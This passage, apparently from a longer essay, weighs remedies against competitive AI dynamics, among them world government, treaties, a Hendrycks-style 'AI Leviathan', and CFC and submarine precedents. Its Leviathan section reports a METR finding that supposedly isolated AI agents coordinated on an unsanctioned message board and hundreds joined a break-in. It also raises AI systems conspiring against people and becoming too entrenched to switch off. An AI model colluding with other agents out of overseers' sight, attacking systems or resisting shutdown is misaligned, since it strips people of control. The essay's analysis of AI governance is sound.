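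According to Assadi, three conditions could each prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that are harmful but competitively useful. Separate countries could coordinate strongly enough to do the same. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that a society could safely ignore its competitors, as some hunter-gatherers on remote islands did before farmers could reach them by sea. If an evolutionary future is inevitable without any of these, then:

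**chance of an evolutionary future ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defensive advantage)**

Each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. If each condition has a one-in-three chance of holding, the chance that none holds is about 30%. Assadi concludes that people should be very confident that at least one condition will hold before ruling out an evolutionary future. No single condition has to be very likely, though, because a 64% chance for each brings the chance that none holds below 5%.

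World government is the riskiest remedy. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that a global dictatorship could be unusually stable because its rulers would see no direct evidence of a better system elsewhere, and because it could stagnate without falling behind a rival.

Small groups can coordinate without a government. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. They enforced the system themselves, which was practical because a fisher who found someone else in his spot knew at once who was cheating.

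Countries have more trouble trusting one another because they may hide their strength and can't easily commit to keeping promises if circumstances change. One remedy is for each country to deposit money that it loses if it is caught cheating. If breaking an AI treaty were worth $10 billion to a country and inspectors had a 50% chance of catching it, the deposit would have to exceed $20 billion. If cheating could bring lasting military dominance, perhaps no deposit would be large enough.

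Another idea is for rivals to jointly build machines that enforce their agreement. Assadi illustrates the difficulty with a 2015 programming contest in which entrants had to hide a flaw in software for checking nuclear warheads. The winning program looked harmless to expert judges but could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead. A country could use the same trick to pretend it had dismantled weapons.

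### The AI Leviathan

Hendrycks proposes an AI Leviathan, a group of AI systems that would cooperate, with human help, to stop any one system from seizing control. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who used *Leviathan* for a state to which people give up power in exchange for protection. Hendrycks compares the group to early human societies, in which ordinary members banded together against would-be tyrants.

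The arrangement works only while no member is stronger than all the others combined. For example, nine systems with 5% of the power each could not restrain a tenth with 55%. Developers and governments would therefore have to prevent this concentration of power from the start, although competition tends to produce it.

The members might also conspire against people. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board before the Hugging Face break-in, and that about 700 joined the attack. This shows that keeping AI systems from coordinating is hard, though it doesn't show that a Leviathan would turn on its makers.

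Hendrycks's answer is to keep the Leviathan dependent on people, much as corals and the algae inside them depend on each other. He admits that evolutionary pressure might eventually lead to a way around this. Entrenchment is also a problem, because a Leviathan that was the only protection against dangerous AI would be among the hardest AI systems to switch off.

Boudry, despite his disagreements with Hendrycks, also expects that people will need tame AI systems to hunt feral ones. His proposal differs from Hendrycks's mainly in how much independence the tame systems would have.

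### Two attempts to control a technology

Assadi cites the limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as an example of countries coordinating successfully. CFCs were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam when scientists discovered these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed to limit CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and later to phase them out. Rich countries had largely stopped making them by 1996, and developing countries followed by 2010.

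The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer members pay for alternatives. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), the economist Scott Barrett argues that the trade restrictions were crucial because they made joining attractive once enough other countries had joined. There was still some cheating. In 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one CFC had been rising since about 2012. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again.

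Submarine warfare was much harder to control. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but France and other countries refused. The major naval powers later agreed that a submarine must not sink a merchant ship before its passengers and crew were safe. Germany accepted the rule in 1936. On the first day of its war with Britain in 1939, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Athenia* without warning. Within a year, Germany had abandoned the rule altogether. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

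| | CFCs | Submarine warfare | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying alone | Usually modest | Possibly losing the war | Modest for some safeguards, very high for some weapons |
| Substitute | Other chemicals | None that did the same job | Safer AI for many uses, people for some |
| Detecting cheats | Air samples | Obvious, but only after an attack | Easier for large data centres than for software |
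| Penalty for outsiders | Lost trade | Retaliation in war | Possibly loss of access to advanced chips |

The Montreal Protocol, which phased out ozone-depleting chemicals, is encouraging evidence that countries can remove an entrenched technology together. But people could keep their refrigerators, because manufacturers switched to other coolants. The protocol is therefore a good precedent for replacing dangerous AI with safer AI that does the same work, but a much weaker one for replacing AI with people. Autonomous weapons seem more comparable to submarines, because an army that gave up either while others kept them could lose a war.

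### Current negotiations

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to agree on common AI safeguards. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the core principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

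EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the proposed Manchester Compact would ask for people to be able to intervene, for incidents to be reported, and for independent bodies to check safety. Reporting and checks would make cheating easier to detect. But the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions made it expensive for countries to stay out, and none of these measures would do that. A government could also formally accept the principle of human control while depending on AI too heavily to switch it off.

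Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), which draws on reporting by Politico, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable among the obstacles to a "coalition of the willing" on AI. Britain is putting an international agreement ahead of its own dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but if the talks stall, Britain may have neither an agreement nor a law.

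Talks on autonomous weapons have been much slower. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, and that governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. This is roughly what one would expect from the history of submarines.

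Winning public support may be less of an obstacle. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes a declaration of 34 principles backed by the American conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, trade unions and religious groups. They want to keep humans in charge and prevent power from becoming concentrated, though a law would be harder to agree on than principles.

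### The case against intervening

Restrictions can do harm by delaying useful technology, which is Boudry's main objection to the precautionary principle. Besides nuclear power and vaccines, he gives the example of Golden Rice, which was genetically modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He blames the ban on Golden Rice for tens of thousands of cases of blindness and stunted growth, though this estimate depends on how many people would have eaten it. A rule that delayed a medical AI by two years could also cause deaths, and nobody would think to count them.

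The Rio Declaration's version of the precautionary principle is more moderate than Boudry suggests, since it calls only for "cost-effective measures". But Müller and colleagues would plan for the worst outcome that experts consider possible, and under that stricter standard a single pessimistic expert could justify almost any restriction. Boudry's objection is much weaker against measures that impose little burden, such as keeping lineage records.

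Rules can also protect established companies from competition. A $10 million safety assessment is 0.1% of annual revenue for a developer that brings in $10 billion, but 50% for one that brings in $20 million. With fewer developers, an agreement would be easier to reach and enforce, but customers would have less choice and power would be more concentrated. Regulators could reduce this problem by applying the most expensive requirements only to the most capable or widely used systems.

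Assadi argues that if competition shapes history more than deliberate choice does, people should be sceptical that good decisions can change the outcome. As a counterexample, he notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though it is generally safer and the restrictions probably hurt their economies. Societies can evidently resist competitive pressure for decades, sometimes for poor reasons. The Montreal Protocol guards against keeping restrictions for poor reasons by requiring its members to review the controls at least every four years in light of new scientific evidence. An AI treaty could do the same, though probably at much shorter intervals.
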